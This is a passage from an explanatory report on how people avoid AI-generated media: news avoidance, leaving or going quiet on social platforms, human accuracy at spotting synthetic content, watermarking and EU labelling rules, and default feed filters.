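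A selective reader also avoids a lot of news but keeps the part she values. She might read one paper for half an hour in the morning, switch off alerts and ignore the news before bed. Toff and colleagues think such habits are probably healthy. People who take breaks from the news report feeling better, and they do not necessarily see much less of it overall. Someone who has stopped looking for news depends on whatever turns up. All news media together attract only about 3% of people's online attention. At that rate, an hour in feeds would include less than two minutes of news, compared with the selective reader's thirty.

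Consistent news avoiders often get their news secondhand, from a partner or parent, or from commentators who reuse facts that reporters gathered. This saves effort, but Toff and colleagues argue that people who depend on others for news do not build up the background knowledge they need to judge new claims. Avoidance can also reinforce itself. Publishers invest in stories for audiences who read and pay, and politicians attend to people who take part in politics, so both have less reason to serve people who have withdrawn.

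Yang (2026), in *More Inclusive, Less Attentive*, found that demographic groups differed less in whether they reached news through social media, search engines and aggregators than in whether they went to news sites directly. But people paid less attention to news they reached through these routes, and those who relied on them saw less news in total. Platforms also control how much news they show. Toff said in 2024 that they had moved away from delivering news, and in 2025 Meta said it would put more news on Facebook.

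Some people who stop following the news still take part in public life. Rachel Lewis, a 32-year-old social media manager in North Carolina, told the Columbia Journalism Review that her local news was no help when she wanted pavements in her neighbourhood. Unlike Sofía, she had a specific question, and she searched her town's Reddit forum instead, found a planning committee for cyclists and pedestrians, and now attends its meetings.

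A selective reader can also end up in Sofía's position. In *From intentional avoidance to estrangement?*, a Swedish study that followed news habits over time, de Bruin found that people who intentionally avoided the news were more likely to become low news users later. For some of them, a temporary break may have become a lasting habit.

### Whether synthetic media adds to avoidance

Synthetic media could lead people to deliberately avoid the news by making it more work to read. Lewis said that when she reads traditional outlets, she wonders whether an article is real, whether AI wrote it and whether the paper still has editors. A survey respondent quoted by Press Gazette in 2024 said that a mixture of real and fake items confused them and gave them a headache. Both are anecdotes, and no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested whether people who see more synthetic media later follow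 less news.

The timing suggests that synthetic media did not cause most of the decline. The table shows the share of people who said they were very or extremely interested in news, using Press Gazette's figures for 2024 and those in the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* (2026).

| Country | 2015 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 70% | 38% | 37% |
| Spain | 85% | 52% | 54% |
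| Argentina | 77% | 45% | 43% |
| United States | 67% | 52% | 48% |

In Britain, 32 points of the 33-point fall in interest had happened by 2024, and Spain has recovered slightly since then. Only in the United States did a substantial part of the fall, four of 19 points, happen in the past two years. Generative AI was already public in 2023 and 2024, so the table does not rule out an early effect of AI, but interest had been falling long before. The 2026 survey was also under way in January, before the rise in AI-written social media posts that GPTZero recorded.

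News avoidance has not consistently risen with concern about fakes either. Concern about false news online rose by at least four points in every Western European country surveyed in 2026, which the Reuters Institute connects to deepfakes, AI slop and political misinformation. Average avoidance across all the countries surveyed stayed flat. Norway had large increases in both, but it also had the royal scandals. When Campante and colleagues showed Süddeutsche Zeitung readers how hard AI pictures are to spot, they visited the newspaper slightly more, though nearly all were already subscribers.

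The unintentional route seems more plausible, and it follows from Prior's argument. Cable gave people who disliked news a few dozen alternatives, while AI can supply endless low-cost videos on whatever subject holds a viewer's attention. If those videos only replace human-made entertainment, people will see as much news as before. If they make feeds more absorbing or replace the occasional news clip, people who see news only by accident will see less of it. The standard survey question would miss this change because these people would not be trying to avoid news.

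## Leaving social platforms and what happens to those who stay

People who stop following the news usually still have their social media feeds. Quitting those platforms is a more direct way to avoid synthetic media, and it is free. But each person who quits also changes the platform for those who stay, who will no longer see that person's posts.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that when a firm, a school or a political party gets worse, people can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Loyalty makes them slower to leave and so gives them more reason to complain. One of his examples was the Nigerian railways, which kept performing badly despite competition from lorries. He concluded that the lorries had taken the customers who cared most about good service and would otherwise have put the most pressure on the managers.

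Hirschman argued that the people who care most about quality leave first if they have something better to go to, which often costs more. Parents who worry about a declining state school will move their children to a good private one if they can afford it. If the only alternative is cheaper and worse, the same parents will be the last to leave. His theory therefore supports the idea that affluent people escape and leave those who stay with a worse platform, but only if the affluent have somewhere better to spend their time.

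### A model of leaving

Imagine a platform with 100 users who each post one item a day, while spammers add S synthetic items. Each user leaves when the synthetic share of posts exceeds their tolerance. Tolerances are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, so a share of 30% would drive out 30 users.

Before anyone leaves, the synthetic share is S ÷ (S + 100). With 60 synthetic items, that is 60 ÷ 160, or 37.5%. The 37 or 38 least tolerant users now leave and stop posting, which raises the share to 49%. Another 11 or so find this too much, and after they go the share is 54%. The process stops when the share, x, equals the fraction of users who have left:

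x = S ÷ (S + 100(1 − x)), which gives x = S ÷ 100.

With 60 synthetic items, the synthetic share of the feed settles at 60% and 40 users remain. With 100, every user leaves, although synthetic items made up only half of the feed at the start.

Whether this produces a class divide depends on which users have low tolerances. If tolerance is unrelated to education, the 40 who remain have about the same mix of education levels as the original 100. But if half the users are graduates and they are the 50 least tolerant, all of them leave, along with ten non-graduates. The 40 people left with a feed that is 60% synthetic are then all non-graduates.

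### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that everyone posts equally often and that leaving costs nothing. Changing either assumption changes the result a great deal.

Suppose the least tolerant users post the most, from two items a day for the least tolerant person down to almost none for the most tolerant. Users still post 100 items a day before anyone leaves, but the first to leave now account for more of them. In that case, 24 synthetic items a day raise the synthetic share to 40%, and more than 25 empty the platform.

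Suppose instead that everyone posts equally but tolerates a synthetic share 30 percentage points higher because they have friends on the platform. With 60 synthetic items, only ten people leave and the synthetic share settles at 40%.

| Synthetic items a day | Share before anyone leaves | Share afterwards, equal posting | Share afterwards, least tolerant post most | Share afterwards, friends add 30 points of tolerance |
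|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17% | 20% | 28% | 17% |
| 60 | 37.5% | 60% | platform empties | 40% |
| 80 | 44% | 80% | platform empties | 50% |
| 100 | 50% | platform empties | platform empties | 58% |

The fixed 30 points are also a simplification, because friends are a reason to stay only while they are still on the platform. A platform could lose few people for years and then many quickly.

Some other omitted factors would slow the decline. Spammers earn less as an audience shrinks, so they might post less, and a platform can rank synthetic items lower. Users also react only to the synthetic items they notice, so someone who mistakes AI pictures for photographs may never reach their limit, however many appear in the feed.

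### Who left X

The best-documented recent departures are from Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in 2022 and renamed X. *Straddling Two Platforms* (2025) maps the communities that moved to Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, and identifies them mainly as professors, scientists, journalists and digital activists. Bluesky, another alternative, grew from three million users when it opened to the public in February 2024 to more than 25.9 million by that December, according to *Who Belongs Together?* (2026).

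*Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration* (Quelle, Denker and colleagues, 2025) matched 276,431 academics on X against the 16.7 million accounts on Bluesky. By December 2024, 18% of the academics had opened a Bluesky account. Among those who had used X since the start of that year, 27% had done so. The share ranged from 13% in medicine and health to 31% in the arts and humanities. Academics who posted more, had more followers and were better connected on X were more likely to join. Citations and other measures of academic standing made little difference.

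This fits Hirschman's prediction that the most committed members leave first. It is also the worst case in the model, because a platform loses the most when heavy posters leave. But most of these academics didn't leave X. By early 2025, only 18.6% of those who had joined Bluesky had deleted their X accounts, compared with 11.5% of those who had not joined. Those who had joined were also less likely to have gone inactive on X (18% against 31%). Quelle and colleagues describe a second account as insurance against what X's owners might do next.

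An academic's chance of joining Bluesky also roughly doubled within a day of a contact joining, then fell back to normal within a week. To separate the influence of contacts from the tendency of similar people to react alike, Quelle and colleagues used Brazil's court-ordered suspension of X in August 2024, comparing academics outside Brazil who had many Brazilian contacts with those who had few or none. In the model, people respond only to the share of content that is synthetic, so it does not capture departures influenced by contacts.

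Synthetic media probably had little to do with the move. The largest wave of departures followed the American election of November 2024, and academics who posted about politics were more likely to leave. Posting about AI was among the three strongest predictors of leaving after adjusting for other factors, but people who post about AI may be enthusiasts, critics or computer scientists.

These examples also overstate the link between education and leaving, because researchers can trace academics and journalists more easily than, say, a warehouse worker who deletes TikTok. Academics use their real names and list their employers, which is one reason Quelle and colleagues chose to study them.

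### Who has left across the whole population

*Shifts in U.S. Social Media Use, 2020–2024* (Törnberg, 2025) compared two rounds of the American National Election Studies, with 7,449 respondents after the 2020 election and 4,964 after the 2024 one. The average number of platforms people used fell only slightly, from 2.69 to 2.61. But the share of people using none rose by about 12 percentage points among those aged 65 and over and by about seven among those aged 18 to 29, while barely changing among those aged 30 to 64.

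The affluent-escape prediction implies that graduates should be leaving social platforms. Törnberg found that they made up a slightly larger share of users in 2024 than in 2020 on nearly every platform, with the clearest increases on X and Reddit. Rising education levels in the American population may account for much of the change, but there is no sign of graduates deserting social media. In Verasight's September 2025 survey, high earners were still at least as likely as low earners to use X, and graduates appeared more likely to use it than people with less schooling. A single survey cannot show who used X before, but better-off people do not appear to have abandoned it.

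The clearest change was in who posts. In 2020, Democratic voters produced far more of the posts on Twitter than Republican voters, with a lead of about 45 points. By 2024, Republicans had a small lead. Democrats still visited, but they posted much less. Törnberg also found that posting fell across all groups, and that people with the strongest dislike of the other party posted most about politics in both years. The people who went quiet had been the loudest critics of the platform's new direction, or at least the most likely ones, and their silence changed what other users saw even though the audience stayed much the same.

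### Staying but no longer posting

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, reports in *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) that 49% of adults on social media actively posted, shared or commented in late 2025, down from 61% in 2024. It changed its survey method between the two surveys and warns that the trend is only indicative, so some of the fall may not be real. Social media use remains common, at 89% of online adults.

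The reasons people gave Ofcom's interviewers have little to do with AI. Some had become wary of leaving a permanent record and preferred posts that disappear after a day. The share of adults who worried that their posts could cause them problems in the future rose from 43% to 49%.

Withdrawal of this kind has the same effect on the feed as leaving, since the human posts disappear either way, but the person still sees the feed. If users in the earlier model with 60 synthetic items stop posting when they reach their limit but keep scrolling, the synthetic share still climbs to 60%, and all 100 people see it instead of 40.

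Ofcom's figures allow a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose that everyone who posts does so equally often and that 20% of a feed was synthetic when 61% of users posted. If the number of synthetic items stayed the same while the share of users posting fell to 49%, the synthetic share of the feed would rise modestly, to about 24%.

Some of the missing posts have probably gone to group chats. Törnberg notes that everyday conversation is moving from open networks to messaging apps and other semi-private spaces. The writer Yancey Strickler described this retreat in his 2019 "dark forest" theory of the internet, which holds that people keep quiet in public because being noticed there has become unpleasant. He was writing before ChatGPT, when the nuisances were advertising, trolls and bots.

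Group chats are free, but how informative they are depends on who is in them. A hospital doctor's chats contain other doctors, who can say within minutes whether a story about a new vaccine is nonsense. A chat among people who know no doctors offers less help, and members may forward synthetic clips they saw in their feeds. Browser extensions that count AI posts in public feeds do not cover these apps, so nobody knows how much synthetic media circulates there or whether it varies with class. The corrections doctors make in group chats also do not reach strangers, who might once have read them on Twitter.

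### When the weakest leave first

The best evidence on what happens when a platform admits large amounts of synthetic media does not fit Hirschman's pattern. In *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, Goldberg and Lam (2025) studied a large marketplace where artists sell stock images to businesses, bloggers and journalists. In December 2022 the marketplace began accepting AI-generated images if sellers labelled them. It excluded AI images from some categories for legal reasons, mainly involving brand names, so Goldberg and Lam could compare similar categories with and without them.

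In the categories that allowed AI, the number of images added each month rose 78%, while the number of active artists who did not use AI fell 23%. Total sales rose 39%. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026) cites an updated version of the study in which sales of images made without AI fell 28%.

The average quality of new images rose by about 2%, measured by the sales a statistical model predicted for them. Images made without AI improved too, which suggests that the weaker artists left. "The good ones stay and the bad ones leave," Goldberg told Waikar (2025) in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*.

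Artists on a marketplace leave because they stop earning, so those who sell least go first. People on a social network mostly post without pay, and leave because they no longer enjoy it. The marketplace also labelled its AI images and checked every submission by hand, and its buyers were searching for a particular picture. Facebook's users have none of these protections. Some of the marketplace's smaller categories did become almost entirely AI-generated, as the platform in the model does at 100 synthetic items, but buyers there bought more than before.

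*Good Question!* (2026) reviews research on volunteers, who may react differently. After photographers on the free image site Unsplash learned that some of their pictures had gone into an AI training collection, they left at a higher rate and uploaded less. Activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, fell sharply after the release of ChatGPT, but Reddit's programming communities had no comparable drop. The researchers attribute the difference to stronger social ties on Reddit, which would have the same effect as the extra 30 points of tolerance in the model.

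### Why people stay

A product has a network effect when it becomes more useful as more people use it. Someone who quits Instagram on their own loses contact with friends who stay, and even a better alternative is of little use until those friends move too. This usually keeps people on a platform they would otherwise leave, and it can keep even those who wish the platform did not exist.

*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) summarises an experiment that tested for this with more than 1,000 American college students. The researchers asked students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks under different conditions. Students might actually be paid, at an amount drawn at random, so they had reason to answer honestly.

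| What would happen for four weeks | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student leaves | would need $55 | would need $47 |
| The student leaves, and others are paid to leave too | would need $39 | would need $37 |
| Everyone taking part at the university leaves, including the student | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

A company would cite the first answer as evidence that customers value its product, but the last shows that the average user would rather nobody had it. 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform's existence. Students who did not use the platforms wanted them gone even more, and 83% of TikTok's non-users would have paid to switch it off for everyone. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked the same about map apps, only 5% of respondents preferred a world without them.

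Fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying among users who wanted the platforms gone. It was the main reason for 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for themselves given what the others do, and everyone ends up worse off.

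The students answered questions about a mass departure that might never happen, because the researchers promised to go ahead only if they recruited two-thirds of a university's students. Participants put the chance of this for Instagram at about 45%. Those who thought it likelier were even more willing to pay, so doubt does not seem to explain the result. The sample is a bigger limitation, because college students live close together and share much of their social life. A 50-year-old who uses Facebook to follow a gardening group may feel far less trapped.

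If the trap is common outside universities too, the number of people who leave is a poor measure of how many are unhappy with what they see. In the model, 90 people stayed on a platform with a 40% synthetic feed because of their friends, and half of the original 100 would have left at a 50% share if leaving had no downside. The trap would also make money less useful than Miklian and Hoelscher suppose, because people can pay for a newspaper subscription but can't pay to move their friends to another platform.

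### What people lose by leaving

Before the American midterm elections of 2018, Hunt Allcott and others paid people to give up Facebook for a month. Those who did became happier and less politically polarised but knew less about the news. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024) describes a much larger experiment before the 2020 presidential election, run with researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms. The researchers recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. A randomly chosen 27% received $150 to stay away for six weeks, and the rest received $25 to stay away for one.

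| Effect of leaving Facebook | Size |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of recent news events | −0.098 s.d. |
| Ability to tell true claims from false ones then circulating | +0.042 s.d. (could be chance) |
| Political participation | −0.167 s.d. |
| Voter turnout | no detectable change |
| Time on Instagram and other social apps | about 10 more minutes a day |
| Time on news apps | about 1 more minute a day |

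Leaving Facebook lowered people's scores on the news questions by a little under a fifth of the gap between graduates and non-graduates, which was 0.54 standard deviations. Those who left were less likely to know, for instance, that police had foiled a plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan, but they were also less likely to believe that millions of people had cast fraudulent ballots. Their political participation fell mostly because they posted about politics and signed petitions online less often.

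Control-group members whose phones the researchers tracked spent about 43 minutes a day on Facebook. People who left Facebook spent about a quarter of that time on other social apps and news apps, with almost none going to news. Leaving a feed to escape synthetic media therefore doesn't automatically lead people to better journalism. It does make them feel slightly better, by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram, according to *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Wittenbrink, 2025).

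Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues (2024) repeated the test during the 2022 French presidential election, with 2,246 regular Facebook users and a payment of €80. In *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, they found that leavers knew less about political news but just as much about sport and entertainment. Across this and the earlier experiments, the loss in political knowledge averaged 0.09 standard deviations. The team had expected graduates and older people to lose more, because those groups see more news, but found no robust difference by education or age.

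Arceneaux and colleagues think Facebook informs people who do not look for news, because their friends post about it. Prior thought cable television had taken away this kind of accidental exposure.

All these experiments have the same weaknesses. They cover only volunteers willing to leave for the sum on offer, and Meta had to invite 10.6 million Facebook users to find the 19,857 who took part. Participants also knew they could come back. Only about 38% of the French group that received nothing but the payment said they had not checked Facebook at all, so the French figures probably understate the effect of leaving completely. More importantly, the latest experiment took place in the spring of 2022, before AI slop became common. A feed with fewer posts by friends and more AI-generated content would teach people less about the news, so people who leave now should lose less knowledge. Nobody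 appears to have repeated the experiment to test this.

### Refusal as a status signal

People may also leave because of how it makes them look. The media scholar Laura Portwood-Stacer studied Facebook abstainers in *Media refusal and conspicuous non-consumption* (2013), using 20 interviews and about 100 articles from 2006 to early 2012. Her title adapts Thorstein Veblen's term "conspicuous consumption", which means buying expensive things so that others will see them. Mentioning that you are not on Facebook can similarly suggest that you have better things to do.

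Portwood-Stacer, in *How We Talk About Media Refusal, Part 3*, draws on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who argued that people judge things by taste only once they have met their practical needs. Someone who is hungry doesn't refuse food because it is bland. Social media also meets practical needs. Ofcom's interviewers met people who ran small shops on Facebook and could not leave without losing customers, whereas a salaried professional with many contacts can leave and be admired for it.

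If avoiding slop became a mark of good taste, affluent people might leave synthetic feeds even where they noticed little difference in quality. This is speculation so far, because Törnberg's figures don't show graduates leaving in large numbers, and Portwood-Stacer interviewed too few people to show how common the motive is. She also saw a drawback to this kind of refusal. With a doctorate in media studies, she could easily have dismissed the television contest *American Idol*, but keeping up with it gave her something to talk about with people of other ages and levels of education.

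## Recognising, labelling and filtering AI-generated media

People can see less synthetic media without leaving a platform or paying, either by recognising it and scrolling past or by turning on a filter. Either would raise f, the fraction of a feed's synthetic media that is removed in the exposure formula. Money matters little here, but skill and the platform's default settings might matter more.

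### How well people recognise it

Most tests show people roughly equal numbers of real and synthetic items, so guessing gets about 50% right. With text, readers do little better than that. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) found that readers could not reliably distinguish human-written news from news by six language models. Small models that anyone can download fooled readers as well as GPT-4o did. Readers improved over their first 15 to 20 judgments, but after about 30 they tired and increasingly answered "fake". In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), which used models as old as GPT-3.5, people identified the origin of 58.6% of AI-written fake stories but only 44.6% of AI-written true ones.

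People do slightly better with video. In November 2025, Xue, Qian and colleagues showed 973 American adults each 18 silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney (*Sure Enough to Share?*, 2026). Participants classified 62.5% of the clips correctly, recognising 61.5% of the synthetic ones and 63.5% of the real ones.

This is a poor basis for filtering a feed. Suppose 20 of every 100 videos are synthetic and a viewer with these abilities skips everything that looks like AI. The viewer skips 12 synthetic videos and 29 real ones, which is more than a third of the real videos. About 8 of the remaining 59 videos are synthetic, so the synthetic share falls from 20% to 13%.

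People's accuracy at recognising AI-generated media depends heavily on which fakes the researchers choose. *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim, 2026) reports that people recognised 79% of clips that AI had animated from a still picture but only 43% of clips made from a written prompt. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) reports that reviewers recognised 60.3% of AI-generated crisis footage, with wide differences between generators. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) measured 54% accuracy on pictures he had picked for their difficulty. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, Kim and Kim (2026) measured 85.2% accuracy on faces that ChatGPT and Google's Imagen 3 had generated in July 2025.

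### Age and education

Kim and Kim's 1,664 participants were between 20 and 69 years old, and the older ones did much worse. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) recalculates their results as sensitivity, or d′, which measures how well a person separates real pictures from synthetic ones (0 means guessing). The last column of the table shows the expected accuracy for someone who does not lean towards either answer, which is Φ(d′ ÷ 2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

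| Age | Sensitivity (d′) | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 20s | 2.33 | 88% |
| 30s | 2.27 | 87% |
| 40s | 1.76 | 81% |
| 50s | 1.24 | 73% |
| 60s | 0.87 | 67% |

Accuracy fell faster with age on phones, by 0.61 percentage points per year, than on computers, by 0.23. Over a 40-year age difference, that is about 24 points on phones and 9 on computers. People may miss small flaws on a small screen. The computer figure is uncertain because few of the computer users were over 40. Many people also look at their feeds on phones.

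Xue and colleagues also found that older people were less accurate but not correspondingly less confident. Overconfidence was not limited to older people. The lowest-scoring quarter of participants got 45% right and had expected 59%, while the highest-scoring quarter got 82% right and had expected 64%. Luck explains much of this pattern. If everyone had the same 62% chance on each of 18 videos, scores would still have a standard deviation of about 11 points, and the actual figure was 14. Differences in skill are therefore smaller than the quarters suggest, and the apparent overconfidence of the worst performers is partly due to bad luck. People who were surer of individual answers than their accuracy justified were also more willing to send videos they thought were real to family or friends.

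In Ofcom's 2026 test, the ability to recognise a fake profile did not simply decline with age. According to Advanced Television's *Ofcom* (2026), the regulator showed British social media users a fake profile, and those aged 16 to 24 did best, with 88% judging it correctly. The groups most likely to misjudge it were aged 25 to 34 (17%) and 35 to 44 (15%), who spend a lot of time online. This suggests that online experience alone does not make people good judges. Judging a fake profile differs from judging a synthetic video, however, because the clues include things like the account's details and behaviour.

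There is much less evidence on education, even though the prediction about the well-off depends on it. Xue and colleagues recorded education and income but linked neither to overconfidence, and their main results do not give accuracy by level of education. *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News* (2025) cites earlier work by Guess and others as finding that detection varies with education, but does not report by how much.

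Practice may matter more than schooling. In *Can Humans Tell?*, people who called themselves familiar with fake news were better at judging authorship (a correlation of 0.35). *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) cites a study by Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer which found that people who often use ChatGPT for writing detect AI text accurately. Xue and colleagues also found that heavier users of AI scored better, though they overestimated their own ability. Since richer and better-educated people use chatbots more, they may be getting more of this practice, which would produce a class gap in recognition. This gap is inferred from two separate findings, and nobody seems to have measured it directly.

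Software is getting better at detecting synthetic media faster than people are. The 80 participants in *FakeParts* (2025) correctly judged 75.3% of clips that were real or partly faked, a higher share than any automated detector in the comparison. By August 2026, the best general-purpose AI models had overtaken even people in their twenties at spotting synthetic portraits, though not at judging how confident to be in their answers. If this continues, people's ability to avoid synthetic media will depend less on their own judgement and more on whether platforms run detection software for them.

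### Marks and where they get lost

A company can also mark its output when the AI system makes it, so that people don't have to guess whether it is AI-generated. One method is a provenance record, which is data inside the file that states which tool made it and carries a digital signature. Editing the record invalidates the signature. The industry standard for these records is C2PA. Because the record is stored separately from the picture within the file, a screenshot copies the picture without the record. A platform can also lose the record when it re-encodes an upload.

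The other method is a watermark, a pattern in the pixels or sound that people do not notice but software can detect. It is harder to lose because it is part of the picture itself. Google uses both methods, and Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, names OpenAI, Apple, ElevenLabs and NVIDIA among Google's partners. The EU's voluntary code of practice likewise calls for companies to combine several layers of marking, including signed metadata, according to Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

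A text watermark works by slightly changing the model's choice of words, since text has no pixels to hide a pattern in. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic is adding one to future Claude models. Anthropic says that it inserts no hidden characters and that readers will not see a difference. In a simplified scheme, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves before each word, and the model slightly favours green words. Ordinary writing contains about 50% green words and watermarked writing perhaps 65%. A watermarked text of 150 words would contain about 98 green words, which would happen by chance in roughly one human text in 8,000. A watermarked text of 30 words would contain about 20, and one human text in 20 would have at least that many by chance.

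Short texts are therefore hard to watermark. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU code, says the drafters settled on a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words, because watermarking shorter texts would harm their quality. Many social media posts and most replies are below that threshold. Rewriting or translating a long text changes the words that carry the watermark.

### What European law now requires

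The EU's AI Act makes marking compulsory under its Article 50 transparency rules, which took effect on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, gave providers of AI systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). That grace period has now expired (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Companies that break the rule face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

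The rules divide the work. A company that provides an AI system must put machine-readable marks in what it generates and offer a way to detect them. A business or professional who uses such a system must visibly label deepfakes, and must also label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. These duties leave out a good deal of what people meet in a feed, as the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) make clear:

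- Private individuals need not label a deepfake they make for non-professional reasons, even if they post it on social media.
- Scenes that could not exist, such as dragons or elephants driving cars, do not count as deepfakes. On that reading the Shrimp Jesus images would probably need no visible label.
- Text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A European newspaper could publish AI-written articles on these terms without telling readers.
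- Platforms that only host other people's material have no labelling duty under the Act, though the Commission strongly encourages them to preserve the marks.

The machine-readable marks cover much more, since companies must mark obvious fantasy, such as a talking dragon, as well as a deepfake of a minister. But people can't see these marks as they scroll. The law requires companies to inform people when they are first exposed to the content. For machine-readable marks, the European Commission interprets this as the moment a person opens the detection tool to check. Someone who takes an AI-generated picture for a photograph has no reason to do that, so the marks help that person only if a platform reads them and shows a label or filters the item out.

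It is too early to tell how many platforms will label AI-generated media that users upload. The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories to the code by 18 November, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. TikTok, Pinterest, Snap and X are not on the list. Signing or not signing does not show whether a company will label uploads, because the marking section concerns a company's own AI tools. It does not oblige Google, for example, to label a video made elsewhere and uploaded to YouTube. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks such as disinformation, and marks could help them do that.

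### The filters on offer

Platforms have started to limit AI-generated content, but few let users switch it off. The table combines measures listed in *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026) with some other well-known tools. The entries for TikTok's slider and the two search engines describe them as of 2025.

| Service | What it does | Cost to the user | Works without the user doing anything |
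|---|---|---|---|
| Deezer, recommendations | Leaves out tracks it detects as AI-made | Part of the service | Yes |
| Deezer, toggle | Lets listeners filter AI-made music themselves | Part of the service | No |
| Snapchat | Stops recommending wholly AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed | Free | Yes |
| Pinterest | Reduces AI-generated images in the feed | Free | No |
| TikTok | Slider for seeing fewer or more AI-generated videos | Free | No |
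| YouTube | Limits earnings from AI copies of other people's videos | Free | Yes, but it hides nothing from viewers |
| DuckDuckGo (search) | Hides AI-generated images | Free | No |
| Kagi (search) | Ranks AI-generated images lower and can exclude them | From $5 a month | Partly |
| GPTZero and Pangram extensions | Label posts that look AI-written | Free to install | No |

Most of these tools are free, which counts against the idea that only affluent people can afford to filter. Kagi is the clearest example of paying to avoid AI-generated media, but it had only about 50,000 paying members in mid-2025. Among the free tools, TikTok's slider reduces AI-generated videos without removing them, and the browser extensions label posts but leave the reader to skip them.

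Published figures on how many people use the free controls are hard to find, but research on other software settings suggests that the number is small. In 2011 Jared Spool, a researcher on software design, described collecting the settings files of several hundred Microsoft Word users. Fewer than 5% had changed any setting. A larger share may use a media filter, because it addresses a common complaint, but users first have to learn that it exists and find the right menu.

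### Why the default matters

A default is whatever happens to people who do nothing. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked Americans in an online experiment whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate. When they had to opt out, 82% stayed donors. A third group had to choose with no default, and 79% agreed. The low opt-in figure therefore came mostly from people not bothering to sign up rather than objecting to donation. Organ donation is a more serious choice than a feed setting, so defaults could have a stronger or weaker effect on feeds.

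Filtering's effect on inequality depends on who uses it. Suppose 20% of a feed is AI-generated and a filter removes three-quarters of that, leaving 5%. The take-up figures below are invented.

| Setting | Graduates who have it on | Others who have it on | Average synthetic share, graduates | Average synthetic share, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off by default, little known | 20% | 5% | 17.0% | 19.3% |
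| Off by default, well known | 70% | 20% | 9.5% | 17.0% |
| On by default | 90% | 95% | 6.5% | 5.8% |

An opt-in filter that few people use barely changes average exposure to AI-generated media, although its users see much less of it. The gap in exposure is widest when the filter becomes popular among graduates first, as chatbots did. Turning the filter on by default nearly removes the gap and most helps people who would never have looked for the setting.

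People's errors in recognising synthetic media strengthen this argument. People who do not notice synthetic media have no reason to leave a platform or look for a filter, so opt-in tools and marks that people have to look up tend to miss those they would help most. On Kim and Kim's figures, a 65-year-old on a phone is much worse at recognising synthetic media than her granddaughter, but a detection tool will not help her if she never opens it.

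As a compromise based on Johnson and Goldstein's third group, a platform could ask each user once whether they want AI-generated media in their feed and require an answer. This would reach people who do not know about the setting without deciding for them. Users would still need to understand the question, and a platform could word it to get the answer it prefers.

A default filter also works only on platforms that set one. Deezer has done so, but TikTok, whose audience is poorer and less educated than most, has not. If services with better-off users filter by default and others do not, exposure to AI-generated media will differ by class even though no individual has tried to avoid it.

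### Objections to filtering by default

Default filters will hide some human work, and the human share of what they hide depends on how common AI posts are. On a platform where AI wrote 5% of posts, a detector that catches 90% of AI posts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones would hide 545 posts in every 10,000. People would have written 95 of those, or 17%. On a platform where AI wrote 42%, only 1.5% of the hidden posts would be human. If the detector wrongly flagged 4% of human posts, the figure for the first platform would rise to 46%. If it wrongly flagged only about one in a thousand, the rate Russell and colleagues found on old newspaper opinion pieces, the figure would fall to 2%. But newspaper prose is easier to classify than a two-line reply.

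The mistakes may also affect some groups more than others. In 2023 Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford found that the detectors of the time wrongly flagged, on average, 61% of English exam essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. Newer detectors are much better, but a platform should check for this bias before it hides posts by default. A label that the author can dispute does less damage than a filter, because the author of a hidden post may never learn that it was hidden.

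Some synthetic media helps people communicate. A man who has lost his voice may speak through an AI copy of it, and an immigrant may use a chatbot to translate her post about a school closure. The EU rules exempt translation, grammar correction and assistive speech from marking, so a filter that relied on marks would tend to let such material through. A detector that judges by style would not distinguish it from other synthetic media, so platforms have good reason to use marks where they exist. Deezer targets only fully AI-generated tracks, and Snapchat has a similar rule for video, so both also spare people who use AI for part of the work.

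Some users like AI-generated videos. This counts more against a ban than against a default filter, since they can turn the filter off.

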